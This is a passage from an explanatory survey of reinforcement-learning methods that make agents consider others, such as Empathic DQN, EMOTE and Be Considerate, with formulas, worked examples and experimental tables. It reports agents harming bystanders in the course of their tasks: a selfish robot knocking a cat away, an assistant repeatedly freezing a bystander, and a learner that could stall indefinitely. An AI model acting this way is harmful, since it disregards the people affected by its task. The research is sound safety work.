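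LASE makes some allowance for ability, because it compares a co-player's action with the other actions open to it. A weak co-player that unexpectedly does its best can earn as large a share as a strong one. But a co-player that does nothing useful gets a share of zero, the same as one that does harm. If none of the co-player's actions can affect the giver, the highest and lowest values in the formula are equal and the share is undefined. Many victims of side effects have no such influence over the agent that harms them. For example, a robot can block another's doorway even if nothing the other robot does affects it.

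## Avoiding harm by imagining the other's position

An agent can take account of others that cannot reward or punish it if it can estimate what their situation is worth to them. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) proposed that the agent make this estimate by imagining itself in the other's place, an idea loosely inspired by the golden rule. Their setting has a single learner and another agent that follows a fixed policy. The learner never sees the other agent's rewards.

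An agent that can imagine another's situation could use that knowledge to help or to compete, so Bussmann and colleagues treat the estimate and its influence on behaviour as separate questions. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) separates them similarly for active inference, a framework in which agents choose actions they expect to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty. There too, each agent uses its own architecture to model others, and a separate weight sets how much their expected outcomes count.

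### Swapping places

Empathic DQN extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a). It trains two networks at once. The first, Q, learns what actions are worth to the agent itself. The second, Q_emp, also takes account of the other agent's position, and the agent normally chooses the action with the highest Q_emp. After each action, the agent does the following:

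1. It observes its own reward r and the new state s′, and updates Q in the usual way.
2. It constructs s′_swap, a copy of the new state in which the two agents have traded places.
3. It finds the highest value that Q gives to any action in s′_swap, and uses this as its estimate of what the other's position is worth.
4. It moves Q_emp(s, a) towards a weighted average of its own value and this estimate.

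The weighted average is

target for Q_emp(s, a) = β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ] + (1 − β) γ max Q(s′_swap, a′)

The selfishness parameter, β, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the agent is an ordinary selfish learner, and at 0, only the other's estimated value counts. Dividing by β gives that estimated value a care weight of (1 − β)/β.

Suppose a robot can either knock a cat out of its way or walk around it. Knocking the cat away is worth 80 to the robot and walking around it 70. If the robot were in the cat's place, it would expect a discounted value of 0 if it were hit and 60 if it were not.

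| | Robot's own value | Value of the cat's position | Q_emp at β = 0.9 | Q_emp at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock the cat away | 80 | 0 | 72 | 40 |
| Walk around the cat | 70 | 60 | 69 | 65 |

The robot knocks the cat away when β is 0.9 and walks around it when β is 0.5. Its choice changes at a β of 6/7, or about 0.86, where the care weight is 1/6. This is again the ratio of gain to harm, since knocking the cat away gains the robot 10 and lowers the value of the cat's position by 60. Here, though, the 60 comes from the robot's own experience rather than the cat's.

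Both maxima in the formula come from Q, the selfish network. The target therefore counts the other's position only once, immediately after the action, and is computed as if the robot were selfish from then on. This is enough to stop a robot that is about to knock the cat away, but it gives the robot no reason to make a long detour to help the cat unless the first step improves the cat's position.

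### A cat and nine batteries

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method with a robot and a cat in a gridworld room. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it remains operative, up to 500 steps, and sees a 5 by 5 window around itself. The cat moves at random. When they collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the cat harms the robot, while a harmed cat leaves the room. Since the cat is the only danger to the robot, a selfish robot gains by harming it.

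The baselines were an ordinary DQN and a DQN with a 100-point reward penalty for harming the cat. Over five runs of each method, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived less well, because they left the danger in the room, but they eventually learned to keep operating without harming the cat. The penalty also reduced harm, but it requires a designer to anticipate the harm and choose the size of the penalty.

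In the other experiment, a robot shares a gridworld with a human and nine batteries. An agent's first battery is worth 1.0 to it, its second 0.9, its third 0.8, and so on. A selfish robot has no reason to leave any for the human, and taking all nine earns it 5.4. If the robot takes five and the human takes four, they earn 4.0 and 3.4, a total of 7.4. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller of the two agents' totals, divided by the sum of both totals. They trained an ordinary DQN and another whose reward shrank as equality fell.

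As selfishness decreased, the robot collected fewer batteries. Equality was highest at a β of 0.5, where the robot gives both positions the same weight. At 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human. However, the human moved at random and would probably collect less than the robot's estimate, which reflects what the robot could collect from the human's position if it acted well. With a less capable co-player, the robot could give up batteries that nobody then picks up.

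In both experiments, the other agent had the same interests as the robot. The collision rule was the same for the robot and the cat, and batteries were worth as much to the human as to the robot. The results show that the method can produce more considerate behaviour when its estimate of another's interests is correct, but the experiments didn't test whether the estimate would be correct for a different kind of agent.

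### When the other agent is different

Physical damage is the best case for the method. A robot that has learned to avoid falling has learned something that applies to most other agents with bodies. But the robot can only generalise from what it has experienced, and Q may be badly wrong about a position it has never occupied. Bussmann and colleagues suggest giving the learner extra reward for visiting states like those it has imagined, so that it understands them better. For dangerous positions, this would mean exposing the learner to the harm it is supposed to recognise.

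The estimate is less reliable when agents have different tastes or tasks. Bussmann and colleagues note that two people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting, and that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall when a cat would not. A robot that applied its own values to the cat would wrongly expect to help it by clearing its path to the socket. Differences in ability cause a similar error. If the robot can open a heavy door, it may underestimate how much closing the door would harm a person who can't open it.

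They propose several ways to limit these errors. One is to count only negative rewards, so that the robot avoids doing to others what would hurt it but doesn't try to give them what it likes. This works better for physical harm than for tasks. Another is to let the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss, so the robot can learn where its estimates are wrong. The robot could also learn the other agent's preferences, though it would then no longer rely on the swap alone.

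The swap is also hard to carry out. Bussmann and colleagues programmed it by hand, including what the robot's sensors would show from the cat's position, and the robot could use it even when the cat was out of sight. Some later methods apply the agent's own reward model to the changes it observes in others' situations, which avoids constructing a swapped state. The original method also considers only one other agent. With several others, an agent could average their estimated values or use the lowest, which would prioritize whoever is worst off.

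### Translating the other's situation

One alternative is to infer the other agent's rewards from its behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) used it to train a learner alongside one agent with a fixed policy. The learner's reward was a weighted average of its own reward and the one it inferred for the other agent. The weight on its own reward rose when its prospects were worse than the other agent's and fell when they were better. In a Pacman game where the ghost was the other agent, this weight averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that led to Pacman's death. Pacman harmed the ghost less often and won more often than a selfish learner did.

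But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. An agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. Senadeera and colleagues also used two gridworlds in which only the learner could open a door that blocked the other agent's way to food pellets. Their method inferred that opening the door was worth 10.8 to the other agent in one layout and −2.3 in the other, although that agent needed the door open in both. In the layout with the negative value, the other agent might be far from the door when it opened, so the benefit came later.

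*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) returns to using the learner's own values, but first translates the other agent's situation. If the learner likes chocolate and the other agent likes liquorice, the learner should imagine the liquorice as chocolate before judging how much the other agent enjoys it. A neural network learns to alter what the other agent sees so that the learner, given the altered scene, would choose the action the other agent took. The training objective also keeps the alterations small. The learner's Q-values for the altered scene then serve as estimates of the other agent's values.

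They tested the method in two games in which the learner could open a door for the other agent and two in which it could earn a reward by harming the other agent. The table gives the rate of each behaviour. The EMOTE figures are for the version that translates a scene one feature at a time.

| Learner | Opens door (other agent locked in) | Opens door (one pellet locked away) | Harms other (both collect pellets) | Harms other (only learner collects pellets) |
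|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Inferred rewards (2022 method) | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| EMOTE | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Hand-written translation | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

EMOTE matched or outperformed the 2022 method in all four games, though the smaller differences are uncertain because many of the figures have margins of 0.10 to 0.15. Being considerate could also lower the learner's win rate, which fell from 0.73 when selfish to 0.44 with EMOTE in the game where only the learner collected pellets. Senadeera and colleagues did not compare EMOTE with Empathic DQN because Empathic DQN's original experiments used a randomly acting agent, so we don't know how much worse a plain swap would have done.

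A learner can translate another agent's goals only into goals it knows from its own experience, so if the other agent's goals are more varied, the learner will reduce them to the few it knows. For example, an agent whose only goal is to collect objects has nothing in its experience that corresponds to another agent's wish to explore.

### Imagining many possible goals

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents considerate self-imagination, a method designed to avoid guessing the other's goal. It gives the learner 30 imaginary goals, each a randomly generated reward function. As the learner moves through the real environment, it updates an estimate Q_i of how well it could do at each goal i. The same real experience can update all 30 estimates, so the method doesn't require a separate simulation for each goal. The approach comes from attainable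 utility preservation, an earlier method for discouraging side effects.

The learner uses these estimates to judge damage to the environment. For each goal, it compares the value of an action a with the value of doing nothing for that step:

penalty = average over i of max(0, Q_i(s, do nothing) − Q_i(s, a))

The penalty counts only losses. Smashing a vase, for example, rules out any goal that requires an intact vase. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the learner is penalized only once for breaking the vase.

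To judge effects on another agent, the learner uses the same 30 estimates from the other's position:

empathy term = average over i of [ Q_i(other's position after a) − Q_i(other's position after doing nothing) ]

The paper's formula evaluates the learner's action as if the learner took it from the other agent's position, but the paper's text describes the comparison given here.

Suppose there are only three goals and a trapped person's position is worth 50, 60 and 40 under them. If an action frees the person and raises these values to 80, 75 and 85, the empathy term is the average of 30, 15 and 45, which is 30. The learner doesn't need to know what the person wants, because being free helps with almost any goal. The learner's reward combines the three parts:

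total reward = (r − k × penalty + w × empathy term) / ((k + w)/2)

Here k is the weight on damage and w is the care weight. When they are equal, the expression becomes r/w minus the penalty plus the empathy term, so higher weights make the learner's own task less important.

Random goals account for differences in tastes and tasks, but the learner still estimates the value of the other's position by what it could do there itself. If the learner can climb stairs, a staircase between a wheelchair user and the exit will not lower its estimate of the user's position. Because the method treats every goal alike, it also favors positions with more options, which may not be what a particular person needs. The Be Considerate experiments instead use a probability distribution over the value functions that others might have.

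Another limitation is that Tong and colleagues' update rule raises Q_i whenever the learner finds a better outcome but never lowers it. In a predictable world, the estimate settles on the best outcome found. If outcomes depended on chance, one lucky result could leave the estimate permanently too high.

### Rescues in the vat world

Tong and colleagues based their test environment on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large vat to save a child who has fallen in. The learner moves on a small grid and can see all of it, while the trapped person never moves. The learner earns 1 for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 per step, with no reward for rescuing anyone and no penalty for breaking vats. A smash breaks every vat directly next to the learner, up to four at once. If the learner walks into a vat, it stays trapped until the episode ends, which gives it the experience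 it needs to recognise the trapped person's situation.

In two of the six layouts, nobody is trapped, and the learner has to choose between a shortcut through vats and a longer route that spares them. In the other four, someone is trapped, and the learner can free them only by smashing a vat, sometimes after a detour. Tong and colleagues trained learners with each term separately and with both. The table shows the share of vats left intact, followed where relevant by the share of people rescued.

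| Layout | Selfish | Damage penalty only | Empathy term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the route | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Person in a vat on the route | 0.01 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| Person in a vat off the route | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| C-shaped layout, nobody trapped | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C-shaped layout, person trapped | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 |
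| Detour needed to spare an empty vat | 0.97 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 1.00 |

The selfish learner nearly always rescued a person whose vat was on its route, but only because breaking the vat gave it a shortcut. When the vat was off the route, it never rescued the person. A learner with only the damage penalty almost never rescued anyone, because a rescue requires breaking something. A learner with only the empathy term rescued everyone but also broke empty vats for shortcuts. The two terms together made rescue the first priority and avoiding damage the second. In the last layout, the learner trained with both terms took a longer route to a square from which it could free the person without breaking an empty vat.

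The result for the C-shaped layout with nobody trapped is weaker than Tong and colleagues suggest. They list their method, the learner with both terms, as avoiding side effects in all six layouts, but in this one it left only two thirds of the vats intact on average, compared with half for the selfish learner. If every episode ended with either half or all of the vats intact, their method still broke half of them in about two thirds of episodes.

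Helping also required little sacrifice from the learner. With the discount factor of 0.99, each extra step on the way to the goal lowers its return by about 0.02, counting both the step penalty and the delay, and detours on such a small grid are short. The learner reached its goal in every layout. The experiments show how it ranks a rescue against a broken vat, but it never had to choose between rescuing someone and completing its own task.

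### The comparison with Empathic DQN

Tong and colleagues also trained an ordinary DQN and Empathic DQN in the six layouts, using six random seeds. All three methods reached the goal. The ordinary DQN broke vats whenever this shortened its route. Empathic DQN did the same, but it rescued people in some layouts. It did well when the person's vat was close to the shortest route and badly when a rescue required a detour. Tong and colleagues conclude that Empathic DQN's capacity for empathy is too weak.

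The target for Q_emp suggests a more specific explanation. Until the vat breaks, the swapped state puts the learner inside it, and the value of that state doesn't change as the learner walks towards the person. The learner therefore has a reason to smash the vat when standing next to it, but no reason to walk there. In Tong and colleagues' method, the empathy term is part of the reward, so Q-learning carries the value of a later rescue back to the steps that lead to it. Using the change in the swapped position's value as a reward might let Empathic DQN do the same without random goals.

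Some layouts also tested whether Empathic DQN would spare an empty vat, which it was not designed to do because there is no other agent whose position it can imagine. Tong and colleagues designed the environment, chose the layouts and ran the comparison themselves, and they don't report the selfishness value they used for Empathic DQN. A lower value might have changed its results, but it would not have fixed the problem with detours.

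Their main objection to Empathic DQN is that it assumes both agents have similar tasks. The vat world doesn't test this objection, because the trapped person has no task and a learner in the same position would also benefit from getting out. A better test would give the person a goal somewhere the learner has no reason to go, and have the vat block only the person's way. Empathic DQN would then assign no benefit to breaking the vat, while a learner with random goals might.

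## The Be Considerate experiments

In the Be Considerate experiments, one agent learns while the others follow fixed policies. In the main setup, the others act only after the learner has finished, like students who use a shared kitchen after a robot has cooked there. The robot can't reward, persuade or train the students, but it can choose what state it leaves the kitchen in.

Empathic DQN evaluates another agent's position by the learner's own abilities. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead gives the learner the other agents' value functions. The conference version (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) also compares this method with one that considers only the learner's own abilities.

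### A bonus for the final state

While it works, the learner receives only its own reward. At the last step, it also receives a bonus that depends on what the final state is worth to others:

before the last step: reward = α_1 r_1

at the last step: reward = α_1 r_1 + γ α_2 F(s′)

Here r_1 is the learner's own reward, s′ is the final state and F is the consideration term. Alamdari and colleagues call α_1 and α_2 caring coefficients. They kept α_1 at 1 in every experiment, so α_2 is the care weight.

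The learner doesn't need to know who will come next or exactly what they will do. It has a set of possible value functions and a probability for each. These can represent different agents or different things that one agent might want. There are three ways to combine them:

- **Expected return:** F is the average of V(s′) over the value functions, weighted by their probabilities.
- **Worst case:** F is the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with a probability above zero.
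- **Losses only:** F is the weighted average of min(V(s′), V(s_0)), where s_0 is the state in which the learner started. Making someone worse off lowers the bonus, but making someone better off doesn't raise it.

Suppose a robot has finished with a shared trolley, and three people are equally likely to need it next. Each of them loses 1 for every step they take to fetch the trolley.

| Where the robot leaves the trolley | Value to each person | Expected return | Worst case | Losses only |
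|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it found it | −10, −10, −4 | −8 | −10 | −8 |
| Near the first two people | −3, −3, −12 | −6 | −12 | −10.7 |
| In between | −8, −8, −7 | −7.7 | −8 | −9 |

If the robot's own costs are the same for all three places, each version leads to a different choice. The expected return is highest with the trolley near the first two people, and the worst case is best with it in between. The losses-only version favours putting the trolley back, because it counts the third person's loss but not the gains to the other two.

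Alamdari and colleagues showed the same pattern with six agents that use different entrances and all want to play with a doll. The learner comes first and decides where to leave it. With a care weight of 10, the expected version placed the doll close to most of the agents, and the worst-case version minimised the distance for the agent furthest away. The losses-only version left the doll where it was, because moving it would have hurt one agent. A selfish learner left with the doll. An earlier workshop paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues), reports the same choices with a care weight of 5.

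In the worst-case version, if one possible user can't complete its task whatever the learner does, the worst case may be equally bad in every final state, and the learner then has no reason to consider anyone else. In the preprint, Alamdari and colleagues mention a loophole in the losses-only version that lets a learner harm someone and then do just enough good to make up for it. If the robot breaks a person's cup but leaves the trolley closer to them, the value of the final state to that person may be no lower than before.

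### Preserving the learner's own future options

The Be Considerate reward builds on a method that doesn't refer to other agents at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. If it breaks a vase, it can't later put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent a bonus for remaining able to complete possible future tasks:

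bonus(s) = β D(s) × sum of P(i) V_i(s)

P(i) is the probability of future task i, V_i(s) is the reward the agent could get on that task starting from state s, and β is the weight on future tasks. D(s) is 1 at the last step and 1 − γ at every earlier step, because Krakovna and colleagues treat 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at each step.

Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. In a predictable environment, V_i(s) is γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away is worth 0.90, and a goal the agent can no longer reach is worth 0.

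The bonus can also make the agent interfere with others. For example, suppose a dish of sushi is on a conveyor belt, with a person waiting at the end to eat it. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer complete any task that involves it, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state with the one it would have reached if it had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. In a predictable environment, the agent gets credit for the lower of the two states' values on each future task. The person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gets no bonus for saving it.

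The comparison has to begin at the start of the task. Suppose an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so an agent that compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, as Tong and colleagues' damage penalty does, has no reason to close the door. Starting the comparison before the agent opened the door gives it a reason to do so.

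Krakovna and colleagues tested Q-learning agents in small gridworlds. With no bonus, the agent broke a vase on its route and pushed a box into a corner from which nobody could recover it. A simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state stopped the agent from breaking the vase but not from pushing the box into the corner. Pushing the box in either direction made the starting state unreachable, so the agent lost the bonus either way and took the shorter route. The future-task bonus prevented both side effects, and the baseline policy stopped the agent from taking the sushi.

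These agents calculated the future-task values exactly, which is practical only in very small environments. Agents that estimated them with a neural network still broke 0.12 vases and cornered 0.22 boxes per episode on average.

If γ is 1, the learner receives the future-task bonus only at the last step. The bonus is then a special case of the expected version of Be Considerate, one where every value function is the learner's own.

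### Four tests in a shared kitchen

Alamdari and colleagues compared three learners in a kitchen where every action reduces an agent's reward by 1. The first was selfish. The second received a bonus based on how well it could do the next agent's task itself, as in the future-task method but without a baseline policy. The third used the expected version of Be Considerate. The care weight was 1 for both bonuses.

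In the table, the number before the slash is how many more steps the learner took than it would have if it had ignored others. The number after the slash is how many more steps the next agent needed than it would have in the original kitchen. The symbol ∞ means the next agent couldn't complete its task.

| Learner | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 / ∞ | 0 / ∞ | 0 / ∞ | 0 / 0 |
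| Bonus based on its own abilities | 1 / 0 | 1 / ∞ | 1 / 1 | 1 / −2 |
| Be Considerate | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −2 |

In Salad, the learner takes ingredients from the fridge. If it leaves the door open, the remaining food spoils and the next agent can't make its meal. Closing the door takes one step. Both agents have the same abilities here, so both kinds of bonus lead to the same behaviour.

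In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen, and the next agent has an allergy. An ordinary cleaning takes one step, but making the kitchen safe for someone with an allergy takes two. The learner has no allergy and could cook there again after an ordinary cleaning. If it values the kitchen by its own abilities, it gains nothing from the second step and leaves the next agent unable to cook. The Be Considerate learner uses the value function of an agent with an allergy, so it takes the second step.

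In Salt, the next agent needs the salt shaker back on the shelves. The tall learner can reach the top shelf as easily as the lower ones, so a bonus based on its own abilities gives it no reason to avoid the top shelf. The next agent is shorter and needs an extra step to get the salt down from there. When the bonus uses the shorter agent's value function, the learner chooses a lower shelf, which takes it no extra time.

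The Cookies environment tests whether a learner will help the next agent, rather than just avoid harming it. The next agent wants to bake, and preheating the oven takes two steps, one to turn it on and one to wait. Both bonuses reward the next agent's gains as well as penalising its losses, so both learners turn on an oven they don't need. A learner penalised only for losses would have left it off. Turning on the oven takes the learner one step and saves the next agent two, so any care weight above 1/2 would have been enough.

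The comparison isolates the effect of knowing others' abilities, because the two bonuses share a formula and differ only in whose value functions they use. But Alamdari and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out this difference, and they gave the learner the correct value functions. They trained the other agents first, froze their policies, and used the resulting values in the learner's bonus. In Peanut, for example, the learner didn't have to find out about the allergy. The kitchen results show how useful this information is to a learner that already has it.

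### Increasing the care weight

Alamdari and colleagues used Craft-World, a gridworld loosely based on Minecraft, to see how behaviour changes with the care weight. An agent has to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a locked factory, and leave. There is only one key, and agents can store it in only two places. Every step gives a reward of −1. The learner goes first, and then a second agent with a fixed policy enters to make its own box.

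The Be Considerate experiments trained the learner at 700 care weights between 0 and 7. At a weight of zero, it left with the key, so the second agent couldn't make a box. At low positive weights, it returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward little or not at all and helped the second agent greatly. At higher weights, it made larger sacrifices, such as bringing extra wood and a second hammer to the factory. Leaving extra wood there reduced the learner's reward by another 12. This helped the second agent only slightly, and the agents' average reward fell.

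The average falls because a learner with a care weight above 1 accepts losses that exceed the other agent's gains. For example, if bringing wood lowers the learner's reward by 12 and raises the second agent's by 4, the learner will do it once the weight is above 3, and their total reward will drop by 8. With a weight of 1, the learner maximises the sum of the two rewards, which is twice their average, so no other weight can lead to a higher average if the learner finds the best policy and has the right value function.

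Credit assignment does not cause the fall in Craft-World, though it may explain why returns peaked below full reward sharing in Willis and colleagues' experiments. Craft-World is small and deterministic and has only one learner, so the learner can find the best policy at every weight.

Alamdari and colleagues also let both agents act at the same time, though still only one of them learned. A bonus at the end would come too late here, so the learner received a share of the other agent's reward at every step. The other agent followed fixed rules. If it needed the key and couldn't find it, it waited at one of the storage places.

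| Care weight | Learner's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the learner's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so a weight of 1/90, or about 0.011, is enough for the learner to return it. When the weight is above 1, the learner lets the second agent use the key first, which lowers the learner's reward by 8, raises the second agent's by 8, and leaves the total unchanged. The second agent follows fixed rules, so the two never have to work out who should go first, as several learners sharing a key would.

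### A fence and a key

A learner with only one care weight can't treat a person it might seriously upset differently from one it might slightly delay, so Alamdari and colleagues also gave each other agent its own weight. In their example, three agents walk to the same exit at different times, and each step costs an agent 1. The shortest route crosses the second agent's garden, and that agent loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The learner goes first and gives the third agent a weight of 1.

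When the learner gave the owner a weight of 0, it walked through the garden. With a weight of 1, it went around. With a weight of 10, it also built a fence, incurring a penalty of 50, so that the third agent had to go around as well.

Suppose the way around is 4 steps longer. By going around, the learner loses 4 and spares the owner 20, which is worthwhile when its care weight for the owner, w, is above 4/20, or 0.2. The fence prevents one more trespass, this time by the third agent. It costs the learner 50 and the third agent 4 extra steps, so the learner builds it only when

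20w > 50 + 4

which means w has to be above 2.7, assuming the fence doesn't lengthen the owner's own route. At a weight of 1, the fence would prevent a loss of 20 at a cost of 54. At 10, the learner counts the owner's loss as 200.

The fence lowers the total reward of the three agents by 34, and the third agent loses some reward because of the learner's concern for the owner. With more people passing, the fence could be worthwhile even at equal weights. If four people would otherwise cross the garden, it would prevent losses of 80 in exchange for a loss of 50 plus 16 extra steps. The right decision therefore depends on both how much the learner cares about the owner and how many people it expects to come after it.

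A second example uses abilities instead of value functions. In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill that an agent can start only from certain states. The learner gets a bonus equal to the care weight times the probability that the next agent will be able to start its option. This bonus depends on whether the next agent can do a task, regardless of how long the task would take.

The learner has collected a package from a locked mail room and must leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents are equally likely to want a package next. Two of them can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area. Room 1 is closest to the learner and the common area is furthest away.

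| Care weight | Where the learner leaves the key | Agents that can reach it | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% | 4 |
| 25 | Common area | 100% | 25 |

Going to Room 2 instead of Room 1 raises the bonus by 0.4 times the care weight. At a weight of 1, that gain is 0.4, less than the penalty for a single step. At a weight of 5 it is 2, so the learner will walk up to two extra steps. Carrying the key to the common area adds another 0.2 times the weight, which is 1 at a weight of 5 and 5 at a weight of 25. The learner's choices therefore imply that the common area is between one and five steps further away than Room 2.

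At a care weight of 5, one agent can't get its package because the learner won't walk the few extra steps to leave the key in the common area. Averaging the bonus across agents gives little weight to an agent whose needs differ from the others'. If the bonus depended on the agent with the least access, the learner would earn it only by leaving the key in the common area. That area is at most seven steps further than Room 1, so a care weight of 8 would be enough to make the learner take the key there.

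### Where the method can go wrong

Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how a learner could obtain a realistic set of value functions. In their experiments, the learner either was certain of the next agent's values or had only a few possibilities to consider. They warn that if its probabilities are wrong, the learner might fail to prevent harm or even cause more by trying to help.

For example, suppose the next agent will bake cookies with probability p. Turning on the oven lowers the learner's reward by 1 and raises the next agent's by 2p on average, so at a care weight of 1 the learner does it if p is above 1/2. If it estimates p at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.1, it will usually heat an oven that nobody uses. Increasing the care weight makes this worse. At a weight of 5, the learner turns on the oven whenever it estimates p to be above 0.1.

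The bonus can also discourage the learner from finishing. The next agent's value function is often negative because that agent receives a negative reward at every step. The learner receives this negative value only when it stops, so if its own steps carried no penalty, it could avoid the negative value by never stopping. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected version if future rewards count in full (γ = 1), every step gives the learner a negative reward, and some policy always finishes. Under these conditions, never finishing would add up to an infinite penalty, which is worse than the finite penalty for finishing.

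All the experiments in Be Considerate set the discount factor γ to 1, but many reinforcement learning systems use a lower value, and then the proof doesn't apply. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, the total reward for carrying on forever is only −100. Suppose the learner is one step from finishing and the next agent's value will be −30. At a care weight of 1, finishing gives the learner about −31, so it finishes. At a weight of 4, finishing gives it about −120, so it is better off carrying on forever. The more considerate learner would then keep the next agent waiting indefinitely. One possible remedy is to subtract V(s_0) from the bonus, so that a learner that leaves others no worse off can finish without a penalty.

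Different agents' rewards may also be on different scales, which is a problem for any method that adds them together. If the garden's owner reported a loss of 40 instead of 20 for the same trespass, the effect on the learner would be the same as doubling its care weight for the owner. The threshold of 0.011 for returning the key is similarly arbitrary, because the second agent's −123 includes a penalty of 100 for failing to make its box. With a penalty of 20, returning the key would have helped the second agent by only 10, and the threshold would have been 0.1. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adjusting the care weights to compensate, but acknowledge that the right values may be hard to find.

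A designer could also choose weights that are unfair or harmful. A negative weight rewards the learner for leaving others worse off. The accurate value functions that help a considerate learner would also help this one do the most damage. In Salt, even a small negative weight would make the tall learner choose the top shelf over a lower one. Individual weights let a designer protect a vulnerable person, but also favour some people over others.

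Finally, people rarely wait for a robot to finish before they act. Alamdari and colleagues say the two-stage setup is a reasonable approximation in some cases, such as a household robot that works while the residents are out. In their experiment with simultaneous agents, the other agent doesn't wait, but it still follows a fixed policy, so it can't learn to take advantage of a considerate robot.

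### Later work on planning, beliefs and fairness

The same research group applied the idea to symbolic planning, in which an agent works out a sequence of actions from an explicit model instead of learning by trial and error. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines negative side effects by their effect on what other agents can do, and shows how a planner can minimise them.

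In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith also extend the work to unintended changes in people's knowledge or beliefs. For example, a robot that tidies the kitchen cupboards may leave everything intact and within reach, but the residents no longer know where to find it. A value function that assumes the residents can see the whole kitchen would miss this harm. Klassen et al. (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, show that an existing method for physical side effects can also prevent some of these changes, but they regard the general problem as unsolved.

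*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the original method as a way to make AI systems respect a variety of human values. The paper has no new experiments, but it suggests two further ways to combine value functions. One gives larger care weights to agents or groups with lower expected returns. The other uses voting to combine the values of people within a group. If people vote by ranking outcomes, nobody gains influence by exaggerating the size of a loss, which would help with the problem of incomparable scales. However, ranking would also remove information about how much worse one outcome is than another.

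*Be Considerate* has one learner, so the final state depends on that learner's choices. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) instead considers groups of robots that do little or no damage individually but cause harm together. For example, one robot parked in a corridor might leave room for people to pass, while two side by side would block it. A penalty designed for each robot on its own would miss this harm.

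### When an assistant has one user and a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) ran more extensive tests in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They trained an assistant to help one user on a 5 by 5 grid that also contained a bystander. The user and the bystander followed fixed policies, so the assistant was again the only learner, but all three agents acted at the same time. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the others' way.

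Yang and colleagues used empowerment instead of value functions. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. They calculated it as the mutual information between the agent's next three actions and the state that follows. An agent has zero empowerment if its actions make no difference to that state. They counted a bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

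The experiments used assistants trained with one of two objectives. The first was to maximise the user's empowerment, and the second was to infer the user's current goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective accounted for the bystander. The table shows the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
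|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant with more abilities didn't always do more harm. The choice of objective made a clear difference only for the two most capable assistants. When the assistant that inferred goals could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly if the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant already modeled the bystander as moving at random, which may be why it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

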